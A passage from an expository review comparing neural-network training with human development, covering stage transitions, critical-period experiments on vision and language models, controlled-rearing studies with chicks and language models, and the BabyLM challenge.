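Kendiukhov reviews a dispute over this effect. Some researchers argue that the sudden appearance of abilities in larger models is a "mirage" created by such scores, and that performance rises smoothly on continuous measures. Others have still found jumps on continuous measures. Olsson's team, for example, found one in how much a model's loss falls as it processes more of a text, a measure with no pass mark. The dispute is mainly about models of different sizes, but researchers can also compare measures across checkpoints from a single run. If a jump disappears when they switch from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer, it came from the scoring.

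### How the time axis changes what looks sudden

The local learning coefficient has no pass mark either, but Hoogland and colleagues measured its slope against the logarithm of training time. On a logarithmic axis, going from step 100 to step 1,000 takes up as much space as going from step 1,000 to step 10,000. The table shows how much of the axis each of their stages would fill:

| Stage | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis from step 100 |
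|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 35% |
| 2 | 11% | 32% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% |
| 4 | 17% | 11% |
| 5 | 66% | 17% |

The model seems to learn nearly everything in a burst at the start when training time is plotted on a linear axis, but a logarithmic axis makes its learning look like a series of more comparable stages.

The choice of axis can also change how abrupt a single transition looks. In the deep linear network, a distinction of strength 1 takes about 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90% of its full strength, however small its starting value. With a starting value of 0.001, this happens between about 2.4τ and 4.6τ, so the elapsed training time nearly doubles during the transition. With a starting value of 0.000001, it happens between about 5.8τ and 8.0τ, and the elapsed time grows by less than 40%. The second transition therefore looks sharper on a logarithmic time axis.

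The choice between a linear and a logarithmic time axis also affects where the boundaries fall. The slope against the logarithm of time equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the time, so the same change per step looks ten times as steep on the logarithmic axis at step 10,000 as at step 1,000. A peak or trough in the curve has a slope of zero on both axes. But where the curve only slows down, the slope may be small enough to count as a plateau on one axis and too large on the other.

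Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries depend on this choice and on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how close to zero the slope has to be. Once they fix these settings, a program finds the boundaries, so nobody can move one to suit a theory. Choosing the settings still takes judgement, as it did in the latent class analyses of the balance scale.

### Sampling often enough to see a change

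The gap between checkpoints limits how precisely a researcher can locate a transition. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, roughly one for every 20 billion tokens of training. At that spacing, induction heads could finish forming before the first checkpoint. It may be enough to compare the order in which many skills appear, but it can't show whether a particular skill appeared suddenly.

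*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) sampled the smallest OLMo 2 model much more densely, every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about once per 2 billion tokens. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart for the first 10,000 steps, then spaced them more widely. It tracked which strategy best explained a model's answers to questions such as which of two countries is larger. In its controlled experiments, models went through three phases, in one of which they relied on how often the names appear in text.

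These studies are analogous to microgenetic studies, and the second also identifies strategies, as Siegler did with children's addition. A psychologist has to guess when a child is about to change, but a researcher who trains a network can find the change afterwards and rerun that part of the training, saving a copy of the network at every step.

### What would show that a boundary is real

A boundary between stages is more credible if it stays in place when researchers change the time axis, the smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints, and if it recurs across seeds. It should also coincide with changes in measures that were not used to find it. Bimodal scores, one of the catastrophe flags, would not be enough, because a network that changed gradually also produced them on the balance-scale task.

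The stages in the small language model meet some of these standards. Stages 1 to 4 recurred in every run, and they roughly coincided with changes in what the model could predict and in what its heads did. But Hoogland and colleagues searched for those changes after finding the boundaries, and so much changes early in training that a search might find something in any interval. A useful control would place boundaries at random and check how often the same measures matched them equally well.

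Experiments that intervene at different times provide stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues removed particular examples from their deep linear network's training for short periods, and the loss changed most when those examples were at their peak influence. In a small language model, they gave extra weight to repeated sequences. This sped up the formation of induction heads far more when it began as the heads were starting to form than when it came earlier. The same data therefore had different effects at different points in training, and the choice of score or axis alone could not produce that difference. These experiments support the existence of distinct periods of learning, but a period in which certain data matter more could still begin and end gradually.

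## Critical-period experiments: early deprivation and late exposure

Critical-period experiments test whether the timing of an experience can have lasting effects. A researcher changes a learner's experience for a while, then restores normal experience and checks whether the learner catches up.

### Covered eyes and second languages

In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel sewed one eye of young kittens shut and found that this early deprivation permanently damaged vision in that eye. In 1980 Carl Olson and Ralph Freeman covered one eye for only 10 to 12 days, starting at different ages, to find out when kittens are most sensitive to deprivation. Childhood cataracts have a similar effect in people. After surgeons remove one, the eye's recovery depends on how early the cataract appeared and how long it lasted.

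For language, researchers compare people who started learning a second language at different ages. In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport tested Korean and Chinese immigrants to the United States and found that those who had started English later were worse at judging whether English sentences were grammatical. The effects of early experience can also disappear. In 2003 Christophe Pallier and colleagues found that Korean-born people whom French families had adopted as children no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. Adults who emigrate, by contrast, rarely forget their first language entirely.

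An older learner has both a more mature brain and more practice in a first language, so these studies can't easily show which makes the difference. A neural network doesn't mature unless a researcher designs it to.

### Blurring a network's early images

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto adapted the kitten experiments to networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 pixels wide to 8 and enlarged it again, which removed fine detail. After a set number of epochs, they switched to the sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of clear input.

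If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up. In the worst cases, its error rate was about three times that of a network that had seen only sharp images. The researchers also applied a 40-epoch period of blur at different points in training. It did the most harm around epoch 30, when accuracy would normally be rising quickly, and little or none late in training. The curves look much like those for kittens.

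Other changes to the early training data had different effects:

| Change early in training | Lasting loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Random noise instead of images | Milder |
| Upside-down images | Almost none |
| Shuffled category labels | Almost none |

Noise did less harm than blur, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest this is because blurred images falsely teach the network that images have no fine detail. Similarly, rearing animals in darkness can lengthen the critical period and make the eventual harm less severe.

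A brief period of blur might be useful. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) describes a hypothesis that newborns' poor eyesight helps the brain combine information over large areas. The network results are compatible with this hypothesis, because blur did little harm if it ended early enough.

The lasting damage might be a result of the learning rate schedule. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs it was about 5% of its starting value, and the network's steps may have been too small for it to recover. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate. The critical period lasted longer but did not go away. However, they fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the main experiment's starting rate. The control shows that a critical period can occur without a falling rate,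 but it doesn't rule out that larger steps would repair the damage.

### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues explain the critical period using Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions depend on a weight:

Fisher information = average of (slope of ln probability)²

The slope is the rate at which an answer's log probability changes as the weight increases. The average is over the training images and the possible answers, with each answer counted in proportion to the probability the network gives it.

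Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". If the slopes of the log-probabilities with respect to weight A are 0.5 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", the weight's Fisher information for that image is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1. If the slopes for weight B are a tenth as large, its Fisher information is only 0.01, and removing weight B would have little effect on the network.

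The total over all weights rose steeply early in training and then fell as accuracy levelled off. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network forms its strong connections early, and that later training mostly works within them.

The results for individual layers are more informative, because two curves that both peak early could match by coincidence. Normally the middle layers held most of the information. Training on blurred images until epoch 100 shifted it towards the top layers, where it stayed after the sharp images returned. When the blur ended sooner, the network partly reorganised. Upside-down images, which did no lasting harm, barely affected the distribution of information across layers.

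### Competition in deep linear networks

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for critical periods in deep linear networks, a much simpler system whose step-like learning Saxe and colleagues had analysed. They kept the learning rate constant.

One network had two separate pathways from input to output, like two eyes. When the researchers blocked one pathway early in training, the other learned every feature of the task. Blocking it midway through training affected only the features that the network hadn't yet learned, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

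The cause is competition between the pathways. With two layers per pathway and small, balanced starting weights, both pathways' shares of a feature grow at the same percentage rate until together they account for all of it. Suppose both shares start at 0.01 and the feature has a strength of 4. If blocking one pathway holds its share at 0.01 while the other's grows to 1, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 after the block ends, and the shares finish at about 0.04 and 3.96. In deeper pathways, the larger share also grows at a faster percentage rate, so the ratio increases.

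Competition also occurs between real eyes, as kittens with one eye covered suffer more than kittens with both covered. In 1972 R. W. Guillery damaged part of the retina in a kitten's open eye and found that the deprived eye took over that part of the view. Kleinman and colleagues found the equivalent when they permanently removed one feature from the open pathway and the blocked pathway learned only that feature.

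But the two-pathway network still learned its task perfectly, because the open pathway compensated. The researchers studied lasting losses of performance by training other deep linear networks to fill in a table of 10,000 numbers after seeing 2,000 of them. A network can fill in the missing numbers when a few underlying patterns generate the whole table, as a few shared tastes might explain people's film ratings. Training a three-layer network for a long time on a table with ten patterns made it worse at filling in a later table with five patterns.

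The damage did not occur when the first table had five patterns or fewer, or when the network could see 3,000 or more of the numbers. A critical period can therefore arise from learning alone, but only under certain conditions, including too little data to correct what the network learned first.

### Restoring a network's ability to learn

Machine-learning researchers study related effects as loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old knowledge.

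Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found the same kind of damage. But resetting the learning rate to its original high value when the blur ended removed almost all of it. Pawlak also started some networks on just 1,000 sharp images, 2% of the training set. This did more harm than the blur, but resetting the learning rate removed the damage completely. So the damage in the founding study was less permanent than it looked, and starting with too few images can also cause it.

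Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, suggest why the learning rate matters so much. If scaling all of a network's weights together leaves its output unchanged, the size of a step matters only relative to the size of the weights. For ordinary gradient steps,

effective learning rate = learning rate / (size of the weights)²

If the weights triple in size, the effective learning rate falls to a ninth, even if the learning rate is constant. A control that holds the learning rate constant may therefore fail to keep a network equally able to change. Lyle and colleagues found that temporarily raising the effective rate helped networks replace features they had learned early.

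In the blur experiments, the sharp images returned all at once, which may also make the problem look worse. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept much more of their plasticity when one task blended gradually into the next.

Language models can lose plasticity too. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. In the larger models, training on the other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn but eventually made it harder. A model with 83 million weights, excluding those that store its vocabulary, began to get worse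 at learning Vietnamese only after the seventh cycle, or 280 billion tokens.

Larger models lasted longer:

languages studied before the decline ≈ 0.000013 × (number of weights)^0.83

This count includes repeats of the same language. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8 but doesn't prevent it. The effect was fairly small, but a falling learning rate can't explain it, because the researchers restarted the rate for each language. Three small models also declined when they trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages.

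### Starting a second language late

Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues varied the age of exposure directly in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, on English paired with German or Finnish. Each language had 600 million tokens, which the models normally went through six times. They compared five schedules:

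| Schedule | How well the model learned the second language | What happened to the first |
|---|---|---|
| One language only | n/a (this model did best in its own language) | It kept improving |
| Both from the start | Slightly worse than, or about as well as, a late start | The model learned both equally well |
| First language, then second | Well | The model forgot almost all of it |
| First language, then both | Better than a complete switch in RoBERTa, worse in GPT-2 | The model kept it |
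| First language, then second with a penalty | Much worse | The model kept part of it |

The most important comparison is between models that learned both languages from the start and models that learned one after the other, because both received the same total input. Starting late did not harm the second language. Longer practice did not protect the first language, since models still lost much of it even when they had gone through the text 48 times before the switch. Ordinary training therefore produced neither critical-period effect.

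The penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, discourages the model from changing weights that the first language depends on:

loss = second-language loss + λ × sum of [Fisher information × (new weight − old weight)²]

With λ set to 20, moving weight A from the earlier example by 0.1 would add 20 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.2 to the loss, while moving weight B by the same amount would add only 0.002. A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second, and a weak one did the reverse. With intermediate penalties, models kept some of the first language and struggled with the second, broadly like people who start a second language late.

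This result shows that a single loss of plasticity could explain both human effects. It can't explain why people would lose plasticity, because the researchers imposed the penalty themselves.

Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when the second language began, which weakens their main result. They acknowledge that this standard practice may have made the models artificially adaptable. In Pawlak's blur experiment, restarting the learning rate nearly repaired the damage.

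Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, ran a similar test on HuBERT, which learns from speech recordings without transcripts. They trained it on child-directed speech in English, French and Japanese. They took ten checkpoints from between 5,000 and 120,000 steps of training in a first language, and trained each for another 120,000 steps in a second. They then tested whether the model could tell English sounds apart, for example by matching a recording of "dig" to another speaker's "dig" rather than "dog".

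Models that started English later generally did as well as or better than those that started earlier. When English came first, models with more English before the switch tended to forget more of it, which is the opposite of the human pattern. But the late starters also had more training in total, which could have helped them regardless of the language. The study used only two random seeds per condition.

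Every model trained first on French or Japanese was worse at English than a model trained only on English for the same number of English steps. The models with the least first-language training tended to do worst, whereas in people the disadvantage grows the later they start the second language.

*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) examined the internal activity of a two-layer GPT-2 that learned English and then German or Finnish. The same kind of penalty reduced changes to the weights important for English by about 6%, but it changed the similarity between the model's internal activity and the English-only model's by less than 0.001 in both main layers. The penalty may have been too weak. The researchers ran each condition only once, did not measure how well the models still predicted English, and always introduced the second language at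 the same point. As they point out, the study doesn't test for a critical period.

### Traces of a forgotten language

A model may keep traces of a language it can no longer use. Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts faster than people who had never heard the language. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for a similar effect in speech-recognition models whose training switched abruptly from one language to another. They did not decay the learning rate, so small updates late in training could not have preserved the first language.

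Models trained on German and then on French soon lost their accuracy in German. After 4,000 steps of French, they predicted the next piece of a German word correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25.4% when the audio was scrambled. By the end of French training, they were almost as accurate in French as French-only models (93.6% against 93.7%). When retrained on German, they reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than the French-only models. They also needed 13% fewer steps than models that had learned English before French, so the advantage came mostly from the earlier German training. The advantage shrank when the researchers swapped the lowest layers with those of a French-only model.

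Plantinga and colleagues argue that critical-period effects can come from experience alone. Their results show that a lasting trace doesn't require a biological window, but not that early exposure leaves a stronger trace than late exposure, because they never gave a model the same amount of German later in training. They also tested longer initial training in four language pairs, and in three the trace was slightly weaker, whereas people who use a first language for longer are less likely to lose it.

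### Why the vision and language results differ

Blurring photographs removes information that the network will need later. Switching languages changes the words and rules, but experience with one language can still help with another. Constantinescu and colleagues found that even training on Java, a programming language, helped a model with English grammar more than training on most human languages did. In this respect, switching languages may be more like turning the photographs upside down, which did no lasting harm.

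A closer equivalent of blur would be a delay in first exposure to any language, as happens to some deaf children. People who learn sign language late as their first language have lasting difficulties with it. Constantinescu and colleagues did not test this, because a model would first have to train on something other than language.

The amount of training may matter too. Forty-eight passes through 600 million tokens is about 29 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of what the 83-million-weight model processed before its ability to learn Vietnamese declined. A much longer first phase might have harmed the second language, though the 48 passes repeated the same text and the 83-million-weight model was trained mostly on new text. Capacity could also explain why much smaller networks around 2000 did have trouble with words introduced late.

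The clearest difference from people is that the networks forget their first language. Ordinary training on a second language doesn't penalize a network for losing the first, so it can reuse the same weights. Adults keep their first language, and whatever protects it may also make a second one harder to learn. Adults also usually keep using their first language, if only in their thoughts, but continued practice alone doesn't make a second language hard for these networks to learn. Models that kept training on their first language retained it and still learned the second well.

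### What this says about human critical periods

The blur experiments show that lasting harm from early deprivation doesn't prove that a biological clock controls learning. Kittens may still have such a clock, and separate evidence suggests that biochemical changes alter the brain's plasticity. Achille and colleagues also say that sharing critical periods with brains doesn't make networks valid models of them.

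The language studies are evidence against the opposite claim, that learning itself gives any successful learner a critical period. They are only weak evidence that people innately lose plasticity, because people differ from these models in many other ways.

Plantinga and colleagues propose treating experience as the default explanation, so that proponents of biological theories must show what maturation adds. This is reasonable for the traces of a forgotten language, because they also appeared in a network that never matured. It is harder to defend for late second-language learning, because experience alone has so far mostly failed to reproduce the difficulty people have.

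## Controlled rearing: choosing what a network experiences

Controlled-rearing experiments change which experiences a learner has, rather than when it has them. The researcher adds or removes one kind of experience, raises or trains a learner with that change, and tests one ability.

Controlled rearing comes from work on animals, and newly hatched chicks suit it unusually well. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* points out that young primates, rats and pigeons need parental care, so their early experience always includes a caregiver. But a chick can walk on its first day and grow up alone in a chamber where a researcher controls everything it sees.

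### Chicks that have seen only one object

In 2013 Justin Wood reported a study of 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then each lived alone in a white chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, which rotated back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on an object like this and stay close to it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, usually from a new angle, and the other showed an unfamiliar one. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% on the familiar view and 69% on new views, where chance was 50%.

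Wood inferred that the newborn brain comes equipped to recognise objects from new angles. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this inference in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* by giving networks much the same experience as the chicks. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a virtual agent saw as it moved around, and trained networks on up to 80,000 of these images without labels. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to tell the two objects apart.

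Five training methods gave average scores of 69% to 83% on views that the classifier had not seen. These scores overstate the networks' ability, because the classifier had learned from labelled images of both objects from the 11 other views. An untrained 34-layer convolutional network also scored 76%. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, and this design helps with pictures even before any learning.

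Some other results are more convincing. A four-layer network that learned only from which frames came close together in time scored 53% before training and 77% afterwards. The researchers also ran a test without labels, measuring how well networks reconstructed each object, as in the autoencoder studies of habituation. The error was usually smaller for the familiar object.

Wood, who worked on both studies, has since changed his conclusion. He and his colleagues now argue that a general ability to learn from sequences of views is enough to explain what the chicks did. The network results show that this experience can be enough for a learner with no built-in knowledge of objects, but they don't establish that chicks start without such knowledge.

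Whether the networks needed less experience than the chicks depends on whether you count repeated images. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 3 million images in its first week, far more than the networks' 80,000. But the networks trained on each image 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations.

### Changing how the learner moves

Once a network passes the test, researchers can remove parts of its experience to find out which parts it needed. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) did this in *Computational origins of shape perception*. Chicks raised with one object can later recognise things by shape, and they tested whether networks would group new objects by shape or by colour.

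They compared convolutional networks with transformers, the design behind most language models, which makes fewer assumptions about how images are organised. Untrained transformers grouped objects by colour. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on recordings from the virtual chamber, changing how the agent moved:

| What the virtual agent did | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
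|---|---|---|
| Moved freely and turned its head | Learned shape | Learned shape |
| The same, but with the frames shuffled | Failed | Failed |
| Moved without turning its head | Partly learned shape | Learned shape |
| Jumped from place to place | Partly learned shape | Learned shape |
| Jumped only nearer or farther | Partly learned shape | Learned shape |
| Jumped only from side to side | Mixed results | Learned shape |

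The smallest transformer failed even with free movement. The object in the chamber was the same throughout, so the other transformers' failures came from losing varied, connected views of it. Convolutional networks could do without much of that variety. The experience needed to develop an ability therefore depends on the learner, which makes it risky to apply these results to chicks or children.

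The results were mixed because one medium-sized transformer learned shape when the others didn't. When Pandey and colleagues trained ten more copies in that condition, four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten after free movement. The difference is suggestive, but ten copies is a small sample.

The training procedure also affected how the networks grouped objects. It randomly altered the colours of many images, making colour an unreliable cue. When the researchers trained transformers on adults' head-camera video without these alterations, the networks still grouped objects by colour. The researchers argue that eyes provide a natural substitute for the alterations, since people see colour best at the centre of their vision. When they kept colour only in a small central area of the video, all but the smallest transformer grouped objects by shape.

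Experiments can also test whether animals need particular experiences. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* describes chicks raised with a single object, either with or without surfaces. The chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects.

### Removing a phrase from the training text

In language research, controlled rearing means editing the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days". English normally puts the number first ("five beautiful days") and doesn't allow "a" before a plural noun, yet people accept the phrase. The researchers asked whether a model could learn this pattern without reading an example.

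They found 2,448 examples in 100 million words of text, in about 0.02% of the sentences. They trained some models on the full text and others on text without these examples. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated other sentences in place of the ones they removed.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For a phrase like "a whopping ninety pages", the model also scored four faulty versions: "a ninety whopping pages", "whopping ninety pages", "a ninety pages" and "a whopping pages". An answer counted as correct only if the good phrase had the highest score:

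score = ln(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone) / number of tokens

Dividing by the probability expected from word frequencies keeps a phrase from scoring high just because its words are common. If the model gives a four-token phrase 10,000 times the probability expected from its word frequencies, the score is ln(10,000) / 4 ≈ 2.3.

Models trained on the full text got about 70% right, and models that had never seen the construction got 47%, which is still far above chance. A model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the good phrase first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which would be correct if the four comparisons were independent, but all four include the same good phrase.

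Two controls strengthen the result. In the first, the researchers replaced the examples with an invented order, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text got only 37% right on the invented pattern, but about 43% on the real one, even though they had never seen it. Something else in English must have favoured the real pattern. The second control tested whether a few hundred examples missed by the search could have taught the models the pattern. The researchers replaced 300 of the real examples with an invented order and left the rest unchanged. The results hardly changed.

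To find out what the models had learned from, they removed related phrases as well:

| What they removed along with the construction | Sentences affected | Effect on the construction's score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | Large fall |
| These, plus sentences like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | Large fall |
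| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large fall |
| Random sentences | 571,874 | Smaller fall |

The falls for "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time" make sense, because both treat a plural quantity as a single unit, as "a beautiful five days" does. The effect of balancing adjectives and numbers may be more superficial, since it also appeared in a simple model that predicts each word from the previous three and that scored 0% on the main test.

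Removing the related phrases mattered much less when the construction stayed in the text. The models could evidently use either source, but the gap between 70% and 47% shows that direct examples still helped a good deal.

### Follow-ups on preference and meaning

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, applied the method to the choice between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog". English speakers tend to put the shorter phrase first, and so did a model trained on 88 million words. This preference remained when the researchers removed every sentence of both types from the training data, but disappeared when they instead switched each one to the other form.

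They then reordered the phrases in all the remaining sentences. The more often the text put long phrases first, the weaker the model's usual preference became. A general word-order pattern in English can therefore affect which order a model prefers in a construction absent from its training text.

These studies test form, but a model could learn where a phrase may appear without learning what it means. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tested both form and meaning for "let alone", which occurred fewer than 300 times in the models' 100 million words of training text. The models scored 88% to 99% on three restrictions that apply to "let alone" but not to "and". One of these rules out "I could lift the orange crate let alone the green crate", which needs a "not". Models still learned such restrictions when trained on text from which the researchers had removed "let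 alone" and related expressions.

To test meaning, the researchers used sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses", which implies that the black pair costs more. The models had to prefer a follow-up sentence consistent with that implication. They scored 4.9%, where guessing would give 25%. This doesn't mean they had learned the opposite meaning, because an item counted only if the model was right both before and after the colours were swapped. A model that always preferred "the red sunglasses are more expensive" would score 0%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 scored 94% when asked in a prompt, so the items are solvable, at least for a model trained on far more text.

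### Training on one child's experience

In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of head-camera recordings from one child, made when the child was 6 to 25 months old. The network learned to match video frames with the transcribed words that the child heard at about the same time. Given a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, it chose the right frame 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of words and frames during training, the score fell to near chance.

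So a network can learn links between some words and objects from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of word meanings. The network scored much lower, about 35%, on clean pictures of unfamiliar examples. It also received written words rather than speech.

A single child can't show how much the result depends on the family. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained language models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families in the BabyView collection. They used text alone, and they also combined families in different ways. These are the results for one of their GPT-2 models, with 50% as chance:

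| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Inheriting properties | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| A sample from all 20 families | 734,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
| Everything from all 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

"Inheriting properties" means working out that a new kind of animal has the features of animals in general. More text clearly helped with grammar, but mixing text from different families without adding more did not reliably help. The models learned almost nothing on the other two tests. Because they had so little text, this result is better evidence about the effect of the amount of text than about what children's conversations contain.

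Models trained on similar amounts of text from different families scored several points apart. Feng and colleagues looked for the causes among 175 features of the text and found that the variety and predictability of word sequences were among the best predictors. But they had only 25 sets of text, some of which overlapped, so a few features could easily have ranked highly by chance.

The probabilities that the models gave to words were no better than simple word frequency at predicting when the children learned those words. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to use such models to explain differences between children.

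### What BabyLM has found

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train the best language model on about as many words as a child encounters. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, whereas commercial models train on trillions. Hélie Bazin, Anouk Barberousse and François Yvon assess its results and related studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*.

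The usual grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The best model in the review scored 86% after training on 100 million words, compared with roughly 90% for individual people. Training on ten times as much text often raises the score only slightly. The winner of the first challenge, for example, scored 80% with 10 million words and 85% with 100 million.

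Child-directed speech has not given models a consistent advantage. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% whether the text was conversations with children or Wikipedia. The winning model in the second challenge trained on text that was only about 10% child-directed speech, and the winner of the 10-million-word track in the third used none. But Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on structures that linguists often cite as evidence for innate grammar, and found that those trained on 10 million words of a child-oriented mixture scored 65%, compared with 49% for those trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. At most 40% of that mixture was child-directed speech, so the higher score may have come from the other text.

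Researchers can also control the order of the text. Children hear more complex sentences as they get older, so entrants tried presenting easy text first, judging difficulty by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. None of these orderings produced consistent gains. Choosing text by its measured influence on the model's predictions had a substantial effect, but parents have no such measurement to guide how they talk to their children.

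### Criticisms of child-sized training

Bazin and colleagues object that nobody has agreed on what a realistic set of text would contain. The second BabyLM collection is 58% transcribed speech, and entrants could replace it with their own text. Some mixing of speech and writing is hard to avoid, because parents read books to children and transcribed speech is scarce. Feng and colleagues note that CHILDES, the main archive of transcribed conversations with children, has only about 29 million words of English. A realistic 100-million-word collection would need a source that doesn't yet exist.

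Repeated passes are a more serious problem for comparisons with children. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has processed a billion. The organisers of the first two challenges set no limit, arguing that people also remember what they have heard and can go on learning from it. Bazin and colleagues reply that this is an assumption about memory for which the organisers gave no evidence. The third and fourth challenges limited training to ten passes. (Misra and Mahowald's models made up to 20.)

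Researchers also disagree about testing models with sentence pairs. Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued in 2024 that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative, so a model that only has to choose between two sentences has an easier test. Jennifer Hu and colleagues defend the pairs, arguing that a sentence's probability depends largely on its meaning, so comparing two sentences that mean nearly the same thing helps to isolate the grammar.

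Bazin and colleagues conclude from the weak effect of child-directed speech that these models don't learn as children do, since more childlike text should otherwise help them. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because psychologists disagree about how much child-directed speech matters, and children in some societies hear very little of it. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, gestures and whatever the speaker is pointing at, which may be what makes such speech useful.

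### What success and failure can prove

In 1965 Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is consistent with many grammars, so children must have innate constraints that lead them to the right one. Since this implies that learning is impossible without such constraints, a single learner that acquired a structure from realistic input without them would refute the claim for that structure. Misra and Mahowald call their result an existence proof in this sense, though mixed text and repeated passes make the input less realistic than a child's.

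A network's failure to learn a rule from limited data proves less than a success would. To turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's "does" to the front, even though "doesn't" comes first. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and found that a transformer preferred the correct rule only 26% of the time. But another network might do better on the same text, and so might the same network with access to sound, pictures or the speaker's intentions. The organisers of BabyLM don't claim to have refuted Chomsky, and Bazin and colleagues accept that the poor results don't support him either.

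Even a clear success doesn't show that children learn in the same way. To test that, researchers need a prediction they can check in people. Misra and Mahowald offer a possible one. Their models usually generalised better after seeing the construction in "a beautiful five days" with many different adjectives and nouns than after seeing a narrower set of examples. Psychologists have found similar benefits of variety when people learn new constructions.

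## Where comparing training with child development misleads

Even a network trained on as much input as a child receives doesn't develop as a child does. It has no natural unit of age, and engineers decide in advance how quickly its weights can change. Such differences can produce learning curves that look like development, so a study needs a separate control for each difference.

### What counts as age

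Researchers can measure how old a network is in training steps, words or epochs, and the answers can differ enormously. The BabyLM rules separate the size of a model's text collection from its exposure, which includes repeats. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which is still one article but ten thousand words of exposure. At the limit for the larger track, this becomes:

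100 million words × 10 readings = 1 billion words of exposure

Bazin and colleagues cite an estimate for children that works out to roughly 10 million words a year. At that rate, the model's training text amounts to 10 years of words if we count it once and 100 years if we count every repetition. Neither figure is clearly right, because a repeated sentence isn't new experience but still changes the weights.

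A third way to measure a model's age is to count training steps. A billion words take 10,000 steps at 100,000 words per step, but only 1,000 steps at a million words per step. Two models could therefore train on the same text the same number of times and still differ tenfold in age by this measure.

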